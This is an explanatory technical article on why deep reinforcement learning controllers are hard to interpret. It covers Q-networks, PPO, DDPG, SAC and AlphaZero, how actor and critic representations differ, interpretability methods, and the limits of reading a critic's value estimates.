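# Why deep reinforcement learning controllers are hard to interpret: networks that choose actions, estimate Q-values and judge actions

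## How a deep reinforcement learning controller works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and changes its settings so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, those settings are the weights of a neural network, a function made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Controllers trained this way play video and board games, make four-legged robots walk, and turn valves with robotic fingers. Developers also use these methods to adjust language models after their initial training.

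Most deep reinforcement learning controllers contain several learned functions. One maps what the controller observes to an action. Another estimates how much reward will follow, and training uses that estimate to measure whether an action turned out better than expected. These functions can be in separate networks or in one, and in some designs a function that was essential during training is not used afterwards. To explain a controller's behaviour, one has to know which functions it contains and which of them still affect its actions.

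### States, rewards and values

Researchers describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the controller is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′, whose probability depends only on s and a. In practice a controller rarely observes the full state. One frame of a video game does not show which way a ball is flying, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fed their network the last four frames together. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, gave a walking robot a short history of observations and actions, because delays and foot contacts meant a single reading was not enough.

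Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 9 if it arrives one step later and for about 3.5 if it arrives ten steps later.

The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy, written μ(s), gives a single action. Researchers also call the policy the actor, and they call a learned function that estimates future reward a critic. A critic can estimate either of two quantities, which Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define in the usual way. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the controller follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy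 afterwards. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The value of taking action a in state s, Q(s,a), is the average of r + γV(s′) over the possible next states s′, where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and V(s′) is the value of the next state. This relation is the Bellman equation, and nearly every training method in the field uses it in some form.

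For example, a controller at a junction can go left or right. Going left gives an immediate reward of 5 and ends the episode. Going right gives a reward of 0, then 10 one step later, after which the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9, and under the current policy the controller goes right 80% of the time.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward now | 5 | 0 |
| Discounted reward one step later | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
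| Action value Q | 5 | 9 |
| Probability under the policy | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Advantage A | 5 − 8.2 = −3.2 | 9 − 8.2 = +0.8 |

The state value of the junction is the average of the two action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action: V = 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2. If training raises the probability of going right to 95%, V rises to 8.8 and the advantage of going right falls from 0.8 to 0.2, even though the action value of going right is still 9. An advantage compares an action with the average under a particular policy, so it shrinks as the policy takes that action more often.

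A controller in training does not know the true values and has to learn them from single steps of experience. It does so with the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value it predicted and the value it would predict one step later, with the reward in hand:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Going right at the junction gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 8.2 = 0.8, which equals the advantage because the values in the example are exact. During training, V is a network's estimate, and any errors in it also affect δ.

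### One network that estimates and selects

The deep Q-network, which Mnih and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind, is a single network with no separate actor. It takes in four grey-scale frames of 84 by 84 pixels and estimates Q for each action the game allows (4 to 18 actions, depending on the game). The program then picks the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose such a network, early in training, outputs 6 for left and 4 for right at the junction. The program would normally go left, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random, and this time it goes right. It stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay memory, which in the Atari experiments held the most recent million frames. It then draws 32 stored transitions at random and computes a target for each:

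y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. If the network already values the next state at 10, the target for going right is 9. The squared error is (9 − 4)² = 25, and a step of gradient descent, a small change to every weight in the direction that reduces the error, moves the output for right upwards. After enough such steps the output for right overtakes the output for left and the behaviour flips. The random draw from memory matters because consecutive frames resemble each other so closely that learning from them in order is inefficient and can become unstable.

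After training, the controller no longer needs the replay memory or the targets, but it still uses the whole network. The same computation estimates the Q-values and selects the action, so an explanation of the Q-values is directly relevant to the controller's behaviour. Only the order of the Q-values affects which action is chosen, so outputs of 105 and 109 would produce the same turn as 5 and 9.

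Interpreting the outputs also requires knowing their scale. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, so that one set of learning parameters would suit games with very different scores. Under that rule, turning left at the junction would earn a reward of 1 immediately, and turning right would earn 1 a step later. The action values would become 1 for left and 0.9 for right, so a perfectly trained network would turn left. Someone who read its outputs as forecasts of the game score would misunderstand both the numbers and the choice. An explanation of a network trained on one game also doesn't carry over to the next game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well, although the architecture and training procedure stayed the same across games.

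### An actor trained by a critic

Actor-critic methods separate choosing actions from judging them. The most widely used is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed at OpenAI and described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Its actor outputs probabilities over actions, and its critic outputs a single number, V(s). The actor and critic can be separate networks, or they can share a stack of layers, called a trunk, and each have their own output layer, called a head.

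One round of training begins with the program running the current policy for a fixed number of steps, usually in several copies of the environment at once. The critic supplies a value for each state along the way, and the program combines the temporal-difference errors into an estimate of each action's advantage:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on rewards received versus the critic's predictions. The program then changes the actor's weights to make actions with a positive estimate more likely and actions with a negative estimate less likely. In the same round, it changes the critic's weights to shrink the squared gap between V(s) and a target value for that state.

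PPO limits how far each round can move the policy. It computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and removes any incentive to push that ratio below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε, where ε is a chosen margin (unrelated to the exploration rate above). With a margin of 0.2, a sampled right turn at the junction, which has an advantage of +0.8, pushes the probability of going right up from 0.80, but the incentive ends at 1.2 × 0.80 = 0.96. A sampled left turn, which has an advantage of −3.2, pushes the probability of going left down from 0.20, and the incentive ends at 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with this margin and −0.39 with no limit or penalty.

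PPO uses V in the advantage estimate and the training loss, but not in the rule that picks an action. A finished PPO controller can therefore run without its critic, and normally does. PPO for language models divides the work in the same way, where *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the learned value function only the task of estimating advantages. Interpreting a PPO critic can thus help explain what influenced the actor during training, but it does not directly explain what the actor does now. Shared trunks complicate this slightly, because the critic's training error helped shape layers that the actor still uses.

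Robot motors accept any torque within a range, so a different kind of critic suits them. A deep Q-network would need one output per action, and Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that an arm with seven joints has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions even with only three settings per joint. Their method, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), uses an actor that outputs one exact action, μ(s), and a critic that takes in the state and the action and outputs Q(s,a).

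In a DDPG training step the program executes the actor's action with some random noise added, stores the result in a replay memory and draws a batch of past transitions. It moves the critic towards the target r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)), where Q′ and μ′ are copies of the two networks that change slowly and so keep the target steady. Then it updates the actor by the chain rule:

gradient for the actor = average of [∇ₐQ(s,a) × ∇μ(s)], evaluated at a = μ(s)

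The left-hand factor is the rate at which the critic's output changes as the action shifts slightly. The right-hand factor is the effect of each of the actor's weights on the action. Reward influences the actor only through the critic, so *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) treats the critic's output as the agent's objective function. If the action at the junction were a steering angle and the critic's output rose as the wheel turned right, the update would make the actor steer further right, whether or not doing so earned more reward.

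Soft actor-critic (SAC) keeps this arrangement with some changes. The actor outputs a probability distribution over actions, and two Q critics train together. The updates use the lower of their two estimates because a single critic tends to overestimate. SAC also rewards the actor for randomness by maximising the expected reward plus α times the policy's entropy, where α is called the temperature. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions. Without limits on the form of the policy, the best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α).

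At the junction, a temperature of about 2.9 makes an 80/20 split the best possible policy. A SAC actor that goes left one time in five may therefore have learned the values perfectly and be following the best policy for its training objective. The critic's estimates also include the entropy bonus, which raises the value of the junction from 8.2 to about 9.6.

Like PPO's V critic, the Q critics of DDPG and SAC play no part in choosing actions after training. In one of the robot experiments by Haarnoja and colleagues, a workstation updated the networks and periodically sent the latest policy to a small four-legged robot, whose on-board computer ran it. The critics therefore did not directly control the robot's motors even during training. The robot learned to walk in about two hours of real-world practice.

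The actor often changes at this point too. In their simulated benchmarks, Haarnoja and colleagues tested SAC with the average action of the distribution instead of a random draw, and Lillicrap and colleagues tested DDPG without noise. If a junction controller switches from going right 80% of the time to always going right, it will earn 9 per visit, but the V critic's estimate for the junction, learned during training, will still be 8.2.

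### A network inside a search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, uses its value estimate during play as well as in training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its single network, which has two heads. Given a board position s, the policy head outputs a vector p of move probabilities, and the value head outputs a number v that estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

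The program chooses each move by combining the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position. Each simulation works down a tree of possible moves, at each point favouring moves that have few visits so far, a high probability from the policy head and a high average value among the positions they led to. The search then converts the number of visits to each move available from the current position into a new set of probabilities, π, which the program uses to choose its move.

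Training consists of games the program plays against itself. When a game ends with result z, the program adjusts the weights to reduce a single loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term pulls the value head towards the actual result, the middle term pulls the policy head towards the probabilities that the search produced, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. In a position where the left-hand move draws and the right-hand move wins, the policy head might initially give the left-hand move 60%. Simulations that go right reach positions with high values, so the search visits the right-hand move more often and may return 80% for it. The program probably plays that move, and training then shifts the policy head's probability for it towards 80%. The policy head therefore learns to predict the result of a search that uses the value head.

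AlphaZero uses its policy head, value head and search during match play. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a conventional engine, and lost none of their 100 games. Silver and colleagues credit the network with concentrating the search on the most promising lines. An explanation of the policy head describes which moves the search tends to examine, but AlphaZero can still play a different move from the one the policy head ranked highest. Explaining the value head, or critic, also helps explain AlphaZero's behaviour, but only together with an explanation of the search.

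### What "black box" means, and how researchers look inside

The people who train these networks can print every weight and, for any input, every activation, the number that each unit produces. The Atari network's layer sizes give a total of about 680,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. The network is still hard to interpret because no single weight corresponds to a rule or a reason. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as not knowing which implicit features a network uses and how it processes them. The term "black box" also has a narrower use, for methods that deliberately study only the controller's observed behaviour, even when the weights are available.

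A saliency map, one of four kinds of tool that come up throughout the literature, is a heat map of the parts of an input that most affect a chosen output. Researchers make one by altering patches of the input and recording how much the output changes, or by computing the output's gradient with respect to each pixel.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a specific concept, such as "the larger reward is on the right", from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not whether the controller uses it.

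In a causal intervention, an experimenter changes activations inside the network and checks whether the output changes as predicted. For example, if the experimenter replaces the activations for "larger reward on the right" with those for "larger reward on the left" and the junction controller turns left, that is evidence that the controller relies on those activations.

A surrogate policy is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that researchers train to imitate the controller. A person can read the tree's rules, but the rules explain the controller only to the extent that the tree's actions match the controller's. Researchers call this degree of match fidelity.

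Surveys mostly sort explanation methods by what they explain. Cheng and colleagues distinguish explanations of input features, critical moments in an episode, influential training data and the policy model itself. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them first by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action, and then by how they do so. Qing and colleagues had earlier sorted methods by the agent's model, the reward, the state and the task. Saulières observes that researchers have not agreed on any one scheme.

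None of these three schemes uses the difference between actor and critic as a main division. Cheng and colleagues, for example, group gradient maps of the policy with gradient maps of the value function, as explanations of features. This does little harm for a deep Q-network, which uses the same outputs to estimate values and choose actions. It matters more for a PPO controller, where the policy picks the actions and the value function may no longer be running.

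## Why the actor and the critic store different information

The actor and critic of a PPO controller receive the same observations, but the actor needs the information that determines the best action, while the critic needs the information that determines how much reward is still to come. Each network first turns an observation into a list of numbers, called its representation, and its last layer computes the output from that list. If the two representations contain different information, working out what the critic stores reveals little about what the actor stores. If the actor and critic share a trunk of layers, those layers store both kinds of information, and it is hard to tell which information affects the controller's actions.

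### An inspector on an assembly line

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between the actor and the critic with a controller that inspects parts on an assembly line. The controller sees the specifications, the parts on the line and which part comes next. It accepts or rejects that part, earns more for a correct decision than for a wrong one, and moves on. The episode ends after the last part, or as soon as the controller accepts a defective one. The number, order and specifications of the parts vary from one level to the next.

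In their definition, the best representation for a role is the one that allows the lowest possible training loss with the fewest distinct codes. The actor's best representation needs only two codes, "accept" and "reject". Once the actor has compared the part with its specification, it can discard both. The critic's best representation needs one code for each possible amount of future reward, which under a perfect policy depends on how many parts remain.

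Suppose there are three parts, half of all parts are defective, a correct decision gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and rewards are not discounted.

| Situation | Best actor code | Best critic code |
|---|---|---|
| Three parts left, next one good | accept | 3 |
| Three parts left, next one defective | reject | 3 |
| One part left, next one good | accept | 1 |
| One part left, next one defective | reject | 1 |

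With three parts left, the critic's code is 3 whether the next part is good or defective, although the two cases require opposite actions. The best strategy for a controller with only this code would be to reject everything, which never ends the episode early and earns 1.5 on average, compared with about 0.9 for accepting everything. The critic's code is therefore correct only for a perfect policy, but it omits whether the part is good or defective, which a perfect policy depends on. The actor's code omits the number of parts left, since "accept" can occur with either one part remaining or three.

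Garcin and colleagues conclude that a shared representation will generally not be best for both roles, and that a shared trunk with limited capacity may lose information the actor needs. The example proves this only for the smallest possible codes. A real trunk has room for hundreds of features and could hold both the state of the next part and the length of the queue. Experiments are needed to measure how much the two roles interfere in practice.

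### How a shared trunk mixes the two

When PPO trains a shared network, both heads send corrections back into the trunk:

gradient for the trunk = gradient of the actor's loss + c × gradient of the critic's loss

The constant c weights the critic's loss and is often set to 0.5. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues point out in *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) that any joint training needs such a weight, and that even with a well-chosen one, one objective may still interfere with the other. According to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trunk dominated by the critic's loss may predict returns well but be poorly suited to improving the policy, while one dominated by the actor's loss can leave the critic inaccurate and make training unstable.

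Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found an example in Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games. A program generates each Procgen level from a random seed, so researchers can train a controller on some levels and test it on others. In the game Ninja, the goal is always to the right, and reaching it earns a reward of 10. Raileanu and Fergus compared two Ninja levels that start with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, one with a black background and one with a blue background. A PPO controller finished the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50.

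The best first move is the same in both levels, but the values differ. With a discount factor of 0.999, which is usual for Procgen, the two opening states have values of about 9.76 and 9.51. Nothing in the opening scene shows how long the level is, so a critic can predict these values only by memorising which background goes with which length. If the actor and critic share a network, this memorised link is stored in layers the actor also uses. An unfamiliar background may then disrupt the actor's choices, even though it is irrelevant to where the actor should go.

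Raileanu and Fergus also trained shared PPO networks on between 200 and 10,000 levels of several games. Networks trained on more levels scored better on new levels and had larger value errors. This fits their account but is weak evidence on its own, because the number of levels could have caused both changes independently.

### Measuring what each network stores

Garcin and colleagues measured the contents of trained networks with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

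I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the sum runs over all pairs of values x and y. If X and Y are independent, the fraction is always 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the mutual information is 0. On the assembly line, the correct action is as uncertain as a coin toss, so its entropy is 1 bit. The actor's code removes all of that uncertainty and therefore carries 1 bit about the correct action, while the critic's code carries 0 bits.

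The experiment covered PPO, phasic policy gradient (PPG) and DCPG, each with a shared trunk and with separate networks. PPG, from Cobbe and colleagues, alternates between improving the policy and teaching the actor's network to predict value. DCPG is a close variant that uses delayed value targets and comes from *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Each controller trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a Procgen game. Garcin and colleagues then sampled 4,096 moments of play and estimated four quantities. In the table, Z is the representation at one moment and Z′ the representation one step later. The percentages are for PPO and compare each separate network with the shared trunk.

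| Quantity | What a high value means | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(Z;L) | The representation reveals which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| I(Z;V) | The representation predicts the reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| I((Z,Z′);A) | Two consecutive representations reveal the action taken between them | +23% | −48% |
| I(Z;Z′) | Consecutive representations are easy to tell from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

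Most of these results match the assembly line example. Whether the actor's code is "accept" or "reject", the next code is equally likely to be either, so consecutive actor codes carry no information about each other. The critic's codes count down from 3 to 2 to 1, so each one predicts the next. The same general division appeared in PPG and DCPG. Garcin and colleagues report that the specialisation also appeared in continuous control tasks with distracting background videos.

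The drop in level information matters because of a bound that Garcin and colleagues derive from earlier work. The gap between a controller's average return on its n training levels and on all levels is at most

√( (2D²/n) × I(Z;L) )

where Z is the actor's representation and every state value lies between −D/2 and D/2. With 200 levels and values between −10 and 10, an actor that could identify every training level might lose up to 4.6 points on new ones, and an actor with no level information would lose nothing. This is only a ceiling, so an actor with plenty of level information can still do well on new levels.

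Separate actor and critic networks have about twice as many parameters as a shared network. To test whether size alone explains their better scores, Garcin and colleagues trained PPO networks with 0.6 million to 4.8 million parameters. A model with separate networks still outperformed a shared model with four times as many parameters.

Some of the differences between the percentages in the table may come from the amount of training. In the shared PPO network, the actor and critic each trained for three passes over every batch of data, whereas the separate actor had one pass and the separate critic nine. The mutual information figures are also estimates, based on distances between neighbouring data points. A representation cannot contain more information about a quantity than the observations it came from, but the estimates were sometimes higher for the representation because the method can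 underestimate the information in high-dimensional images. As with a probe, a high value does not show that the actor uses that information.

Another limit is that all three algorithms are on-policy, meaning that the policy learns only from data it has just collected. DDPG and SAC are off-policy, meaning that they reuse old data, and the assembly-line argument changes for their Q critics. When three parts are left and the next one is good, accepting it is worth 3 and rejecting it is worth 2. If the part is defective, accepting it is worth 0 and rejecting it is worth 3. A Q critic therefore needs information about both whether the part is defective, as the actor does, and how many parts are left.

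Some off-policy designs depend on this overlap. *Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control* (2021) describes a version of SAC in which the actor and two critics share one memory module, trained only by the critics' losses. The reasoning is that critics must learn the values of all actions, so training them should produce richer features than training the actor. The split that Garcin and colleagues measured may well be smaller in such systems, and they list off-policy methods as future work.

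### How a separate critic still influences the actor

Surprisingly, the actor's representation in separate PPO held 37% more information about value than the shared trunk did (see the table), even though nothing in separate PPO trains the actor to predict value. The actor and critic shared no weights and had separate optimisers, so their only link was the critic's part in the advantage estimate.

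Through that link, an error in the critic can change which experiences the controller has. In the junction example, going left earns 5 and going right leads to a state worth 10. If the critic wrongly values that state at 5, the one-step estimate for going right is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is less than the 5 for going left. The updates push the actor left, and the controller then rarely visits the right-hand branch, so both networks get little further data from it.

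Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations for the extra value information. The critic might have steered the policy towards situations whose observations contain more of it, so that the actor's representation would hold more without any change in how the actor processes an observation. Or the advantage estimates might have transferred knowledge, making the actor better at extracting value information from whatever it sees. To separate these, they divided the information in the representation by the information in the observations O:

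C = I(Z;V) / I(O;V), with a maximum of 1

If knowledge had passed to the actor, this fraction should have risen. It was 89.3% for the shared network and 90.1% for the separate actor, a difference well within the margin of error. The observations themselves did contain more value information. Garcin and colleagues concluded that, at least in PPO, the critic affects the actor's representation by changing which data the controller collects.

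They then altered the critic directly by adding a training objective, MICo, which makes the distance between two representations reflect the difference in value between the two states. When they applied MICo only to the critic, the observations in most cases contained more information about value, and the controller performed worse. Training the actor to predict advantages had little effect by itself. In PPO on Procgen, the two changes together sharply improved performance and reduced the information about value in the observations, which suggests that a suitable objective for the actor can cancel the critic's bias.

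The case against direct transfer is less complete than the case for an effect on data collection. The fractions have standard errors of 2 to 4 percentage points, so a small transfer could have gone unnoticed. Another measurement also fits poorly with the absence of direct transfer. When MICo was applied to the critic, the actor extracted 60% of the available level information, up from 52%. A change in data collection does not obviously explain this rise, because the policy does not choose which level it plays. The test cannot settle the question for PPG and DCPG, because these methods deliberately transfer value information to the actor.

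Removing the critic after training does not remove its influence, because the critic affected the data the actor learned from. An actor may respond to a feature because the critic once led it into situations where that feature was common, and a researcher could not learn this from the actor's weights or present behaviour.

### When value information helps the actor

PPG seems to contradict the argument for separation, because it deliberately puts value information into the actor's network and performs better for it. In its policy phase, PPG trains a separate actor and critic much as PPO does. After 32 rounds it starts an auxiliary phase, using all the data from those rounds. The actor's network has an extra value head, and the program trains the whole network to reduce

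L = ½(V(s) − V_target)² + β × KL(π_old, π)

The first term trains the extra head, and through it the actor's trunk, to predict value. This is a form of distillation, which means training one network to reproduce what another has learned. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones, to keep the actor's behaviour roughly constant while its internal features change. The extra head serves only to train the trunk, so finding a working value predictor inside a finished PPG actor does not show that the actor uses it to choose actions.

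Cobbe and colleagues found that PPG learned from less experience than PPO in nearly every Procgen game. A version with one shared network did almost as well, provided that the critic's gradient did not reach the trunk during the policy phase. So the timing of the critic's corrections seems to matter more than whether the actor and critic share layers. PPG also did well outside its creators' tests. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that the top two teams for performance on new levels in a 2020 Procgen competition both used variants of PPG.

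Garcin and colleagues explain the apparent contradiction by splitting value information into two parts:

I(Z;V) = I(Z;V|L) + [ I(Z;L) − I(Z;L|V) ]

The first part holds across levels, for example that being near the goal is good. The part in square brackets is specific to individual levels, for example that black backgrounds mean short levels. An auxiliary phase in PPG uses 32 times as much data as a PPO update, and a larger, more varied batch favours general facts. When Garcin and colleagues varied the size of the auxiliary batch, both performance and the value information in the actor rose only when the batches were large and diverse. They suggest that the actor benefits from almost any general fact, and that whether the fact concerns value matters less.

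Raileanu and Fergus instead kept the networks separate and trained the actor's network to predict advantages, which depend less on the length of a level. On a scale where PPO scores 100, PPG scored higher than their method on training levels (145 against 131) but lower on new ones (152 against 162), as one would expect if distillation still passes on some level-specific facts. When they replaced advantage prediction with value prediction, results on new levels fell in the four games they tested. Garcin and colleagues, however, found that advantage prediction made no noticeable difference to their controllers.

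The evidence on plain separation is also inconsistent. Cobbe and colleagues called sharing features "critical" in Procgen, after finding that PPO did much worse with two separate networks. Raileanu and Fergus think this happens because the actor's own training signal is too sparse and noisy to teach a network to process images. Yet Garcin and colleagues trained separate PPO networks on images, and these outperformed the shared ones. The number of training passes may explain the different results. Cobbe and colleagues found that one pass over the data was almost always enough for the actor, and that extra passes helped PPO mainly by training the critic. Garcin and colleagues gave their separate critic nine passes. Nobody has shown that this explains the whole disagreement, but "separate networks" can refer to quite different training procedures.

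### Learning from moving targets

An image classifier learns from labels that stay the same throughout training, whereas an actor and critic keep changing each other's targets. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds of change. As the policy improves, the controller reaches new states. The true values also change, as the junction's state value did when the policy began to go right more often. Because the critic learns partly from its own predictions for the next state, its targets would keep shifting for a while even if the policy stopped changing.

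PPG adds another source of outdated targets because its auxiliary phase uses value targets from up to 32 policy updates earlier. *DNA* (2022), which proposes a two-network alternative, warns that these targets can conflict with the values of the current policy. One team in the Procgen competition recalculated the targets with the latest critic before each auxiliary phase and found that its controller then needed less experience.

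Changes also spread to states that an update was not meant to affect. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, study this under the name of churn. For a small update based on one state s and action a, the change in the critic's output for another state and action is approximately

change in Q(s̄,ā) ≈ α × [∇Q(s̄,ā) · ∇Q(s,a)] × δ

where α is the step size, δ is the error being corrected, and each ∇Q lists how strongly the output depends on each weight. If the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, the product in brackets is large, and correcting one estimate moves the other. Tang and Berseth cite a finding that a single update to a deep Q-network variant changed the preferred action in about 10% of stored states.

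In actor-critic methods, these unintended changes, or churn, can compound. Churn in the critic alters the direction of the actor's updates, and churn in the actor alters the values that the critic should learn. Tang and Berseth reduced churn by penalising changes to the outputs for a second batch of data that the update was not supposed to affect. The penalty improved learning in a range of tasks, which is good evidence that churn harms learning. Because of churn, part of what a finished network computes in a given situation may have no connection to any reward the controller received there.

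### Whether old circuits remain

If the training targets keep moving, a trained network might contain remnants of earlier stages. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda conjectures that reinforcement learning leaves behind many circuits (groups of connected units that carry out a particular computation) that were useful early in training but are now obsolete. He suggests training a fresh network to copy the finished controller's outputs. The copy might be easier to interpret because it would never have gone through the early stages.

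The closest early evidence comes from Igl and colleagues, who tested a related idea on image classification, where they could control how the data changed. They trained networks for 2,500 passes over the data and corrupted the training set during the first 1,000, for example with wrong labels that they gradually corrected. This barely affected final accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on new images stayed lower, even after 1,500 passes on clean data. In a follow-up experiment, early features that were nearly useless for the final task did little harm. Early features that were fairly useful but not ideal did the most harm, apparently because the network kept building on them.

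Igl and colleagues call these legacy features. The network still uses them, unlike Nanda's obsolete circuits. The evidence for them in reinforcement learning is indirect. Periodically copying a PPO controller into a fresh network improved its results on new Procgen levels. In the game Climber, results improved on new levels but not on the training levels, which suggests that the copy had learned better features for the same behaviour.

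In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained PPO controllers to play the card game *Slay the Spire 2*. In an early controller trained with large update steps, nearly half the units became dormant, meaning their average activity was at most a tenth of their layer's average. Controllers trained with much smaller steps had no dormant units in their main layers after billions of decisions. One of them, after 3.5 billion decisions, adapted to a new version of the game as quickly as a fresh copy of itself. Long training therefore does not always reduce a network's ability to learn, but a network that learns quickly could still contain obsolete circuits.

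In the same study, a controller's training history affected its choices. The controller took a card named *Forgotten Ritual* in three out of four opportunities, until an update to the game made the card harder to use and the controller stopped taking it. Wang and colleagues then restored the card's original rule, but the controller took the card in none of its 156 opportunities. It still played the old version of the game as well as a controller that had never left that version, yet the two made different choices, and the current rewards would not explain why. The preference had halved within about 35 million decisions, but with further training it took 400 to 500 million to recover to half its former level.

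Researchers are also developing ways to track what a network has learned as it trains. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) uses saliency maps to track how strongly a controller relies on each object in a game as it learns. For language models, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a method that defines one set of features for the original model and all its later checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Without a common set, a feature found at one checkpoint may have no obvious counterpart at the next. For this reason, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that an explanation that holds for one checkpoint may not apply to another.

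*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that the most important features changed much more between checkpoints in a language model tuned with reinforcement learning than in one tuned on example answers. This shows that features lose their importance during training, as Nanda's conjecture requires, but not whether the circuits behind them remain. Testing that would require finding a circuit that once affected the controller's actions, then showing that it still runs in the finished network and that removing it changes nothing. None of these studies does this for a reinforcement learning controller.

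Nanda's proposed copy could also mislead, because a copy that is easier to read may compute its actions differently from the controller it was meant to explain. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compared the language model GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a copy with half as many layers. One well-studied circuit had collapsed in the copy, and another had moved to different layers. A copy of the same size would not lose layers, but the fresh networks of Igl and colleagues also differed from their originals on new levels.

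## What a critic's numbers mean and how far they can be trusted

A critic's output can be misread, even though it is a single number on the same scale as the reward and looks easier to interpret than a layer of activations. A high value does not necessarily identify the controller's goal or predict its score, even if the critic has learned its task perfectly. Real critics also make large errors.

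### Values describe one policy

A value assumes that the controller keeps following the same policy, so an action can have a low value because of mistakes the policy makes later. Suppose that going right at the junction leads to a second junction, where one exit gives a reward of 10, the other gives nothing, and the policy still picks between them at random. The second junction is then worth 5, and going right at the first is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, less than the 5 for going left. The critic's values are correct, and left is the better choice for this policy. If the policy always took the rewarded exit at the second junction, going right at the first would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

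Random choices during training lower the critic's values in the same way. This is why its value for the original junction stayed at 8.2 even though the finished controller always went right and earned 9.

The discount factor can also change the ranking of actions. With γ = 0.4 instead of 0.9, going right at the original junction is worth 4 and going left is still worth 5, so a perfect critic would rank left first. Discounting also makes values much smaller than scores. In *A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning*, Roditis, Filntisis and Maragos (2026) trained a variant of SAC to control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The trained controller's average score was about 7,170. If that reward arrived evenly over a full episode, the correct value at the start would be about 717.

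These points also apply to Q-values that researchers split by source of reward, since each part is still relative to a policy and a discount. They matter most when developers reuse a critic with a policy it did not learn from. *ABI* (2026) derives a limit on how far this can distort the critic's comparisons. The estimated gap between two actions can be wrong by at most

η + δ

where η is the spread of the critic's errors across the candidate actions, and δ is the spread in how much the change of policy alters the value of what follows each action. In the example with two junctions, mastering the second one raises the value of going right by 4.5 and leaves the value of going left unchanged, so δ is 4.5. The old critic's gap of 0.5 in favour of left is far smaller than that, so its ranking might not survive the change of policy, and here it reverses. An error that is the same for every action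 adds nothing to the limit.

### Only differences between actions matter

Adding 100 to both Q-values at the junction changes neither a deep Q-network's choice nor the policies that SAC and DDPG learn. In SAC's ideal policy, the extra 100 multiplies every exp(Q/α) by the same factor, which cancels because the probabilities must sum to 1. DDPG's actor uses only the slope of Q, which stays the same when a constant is added.

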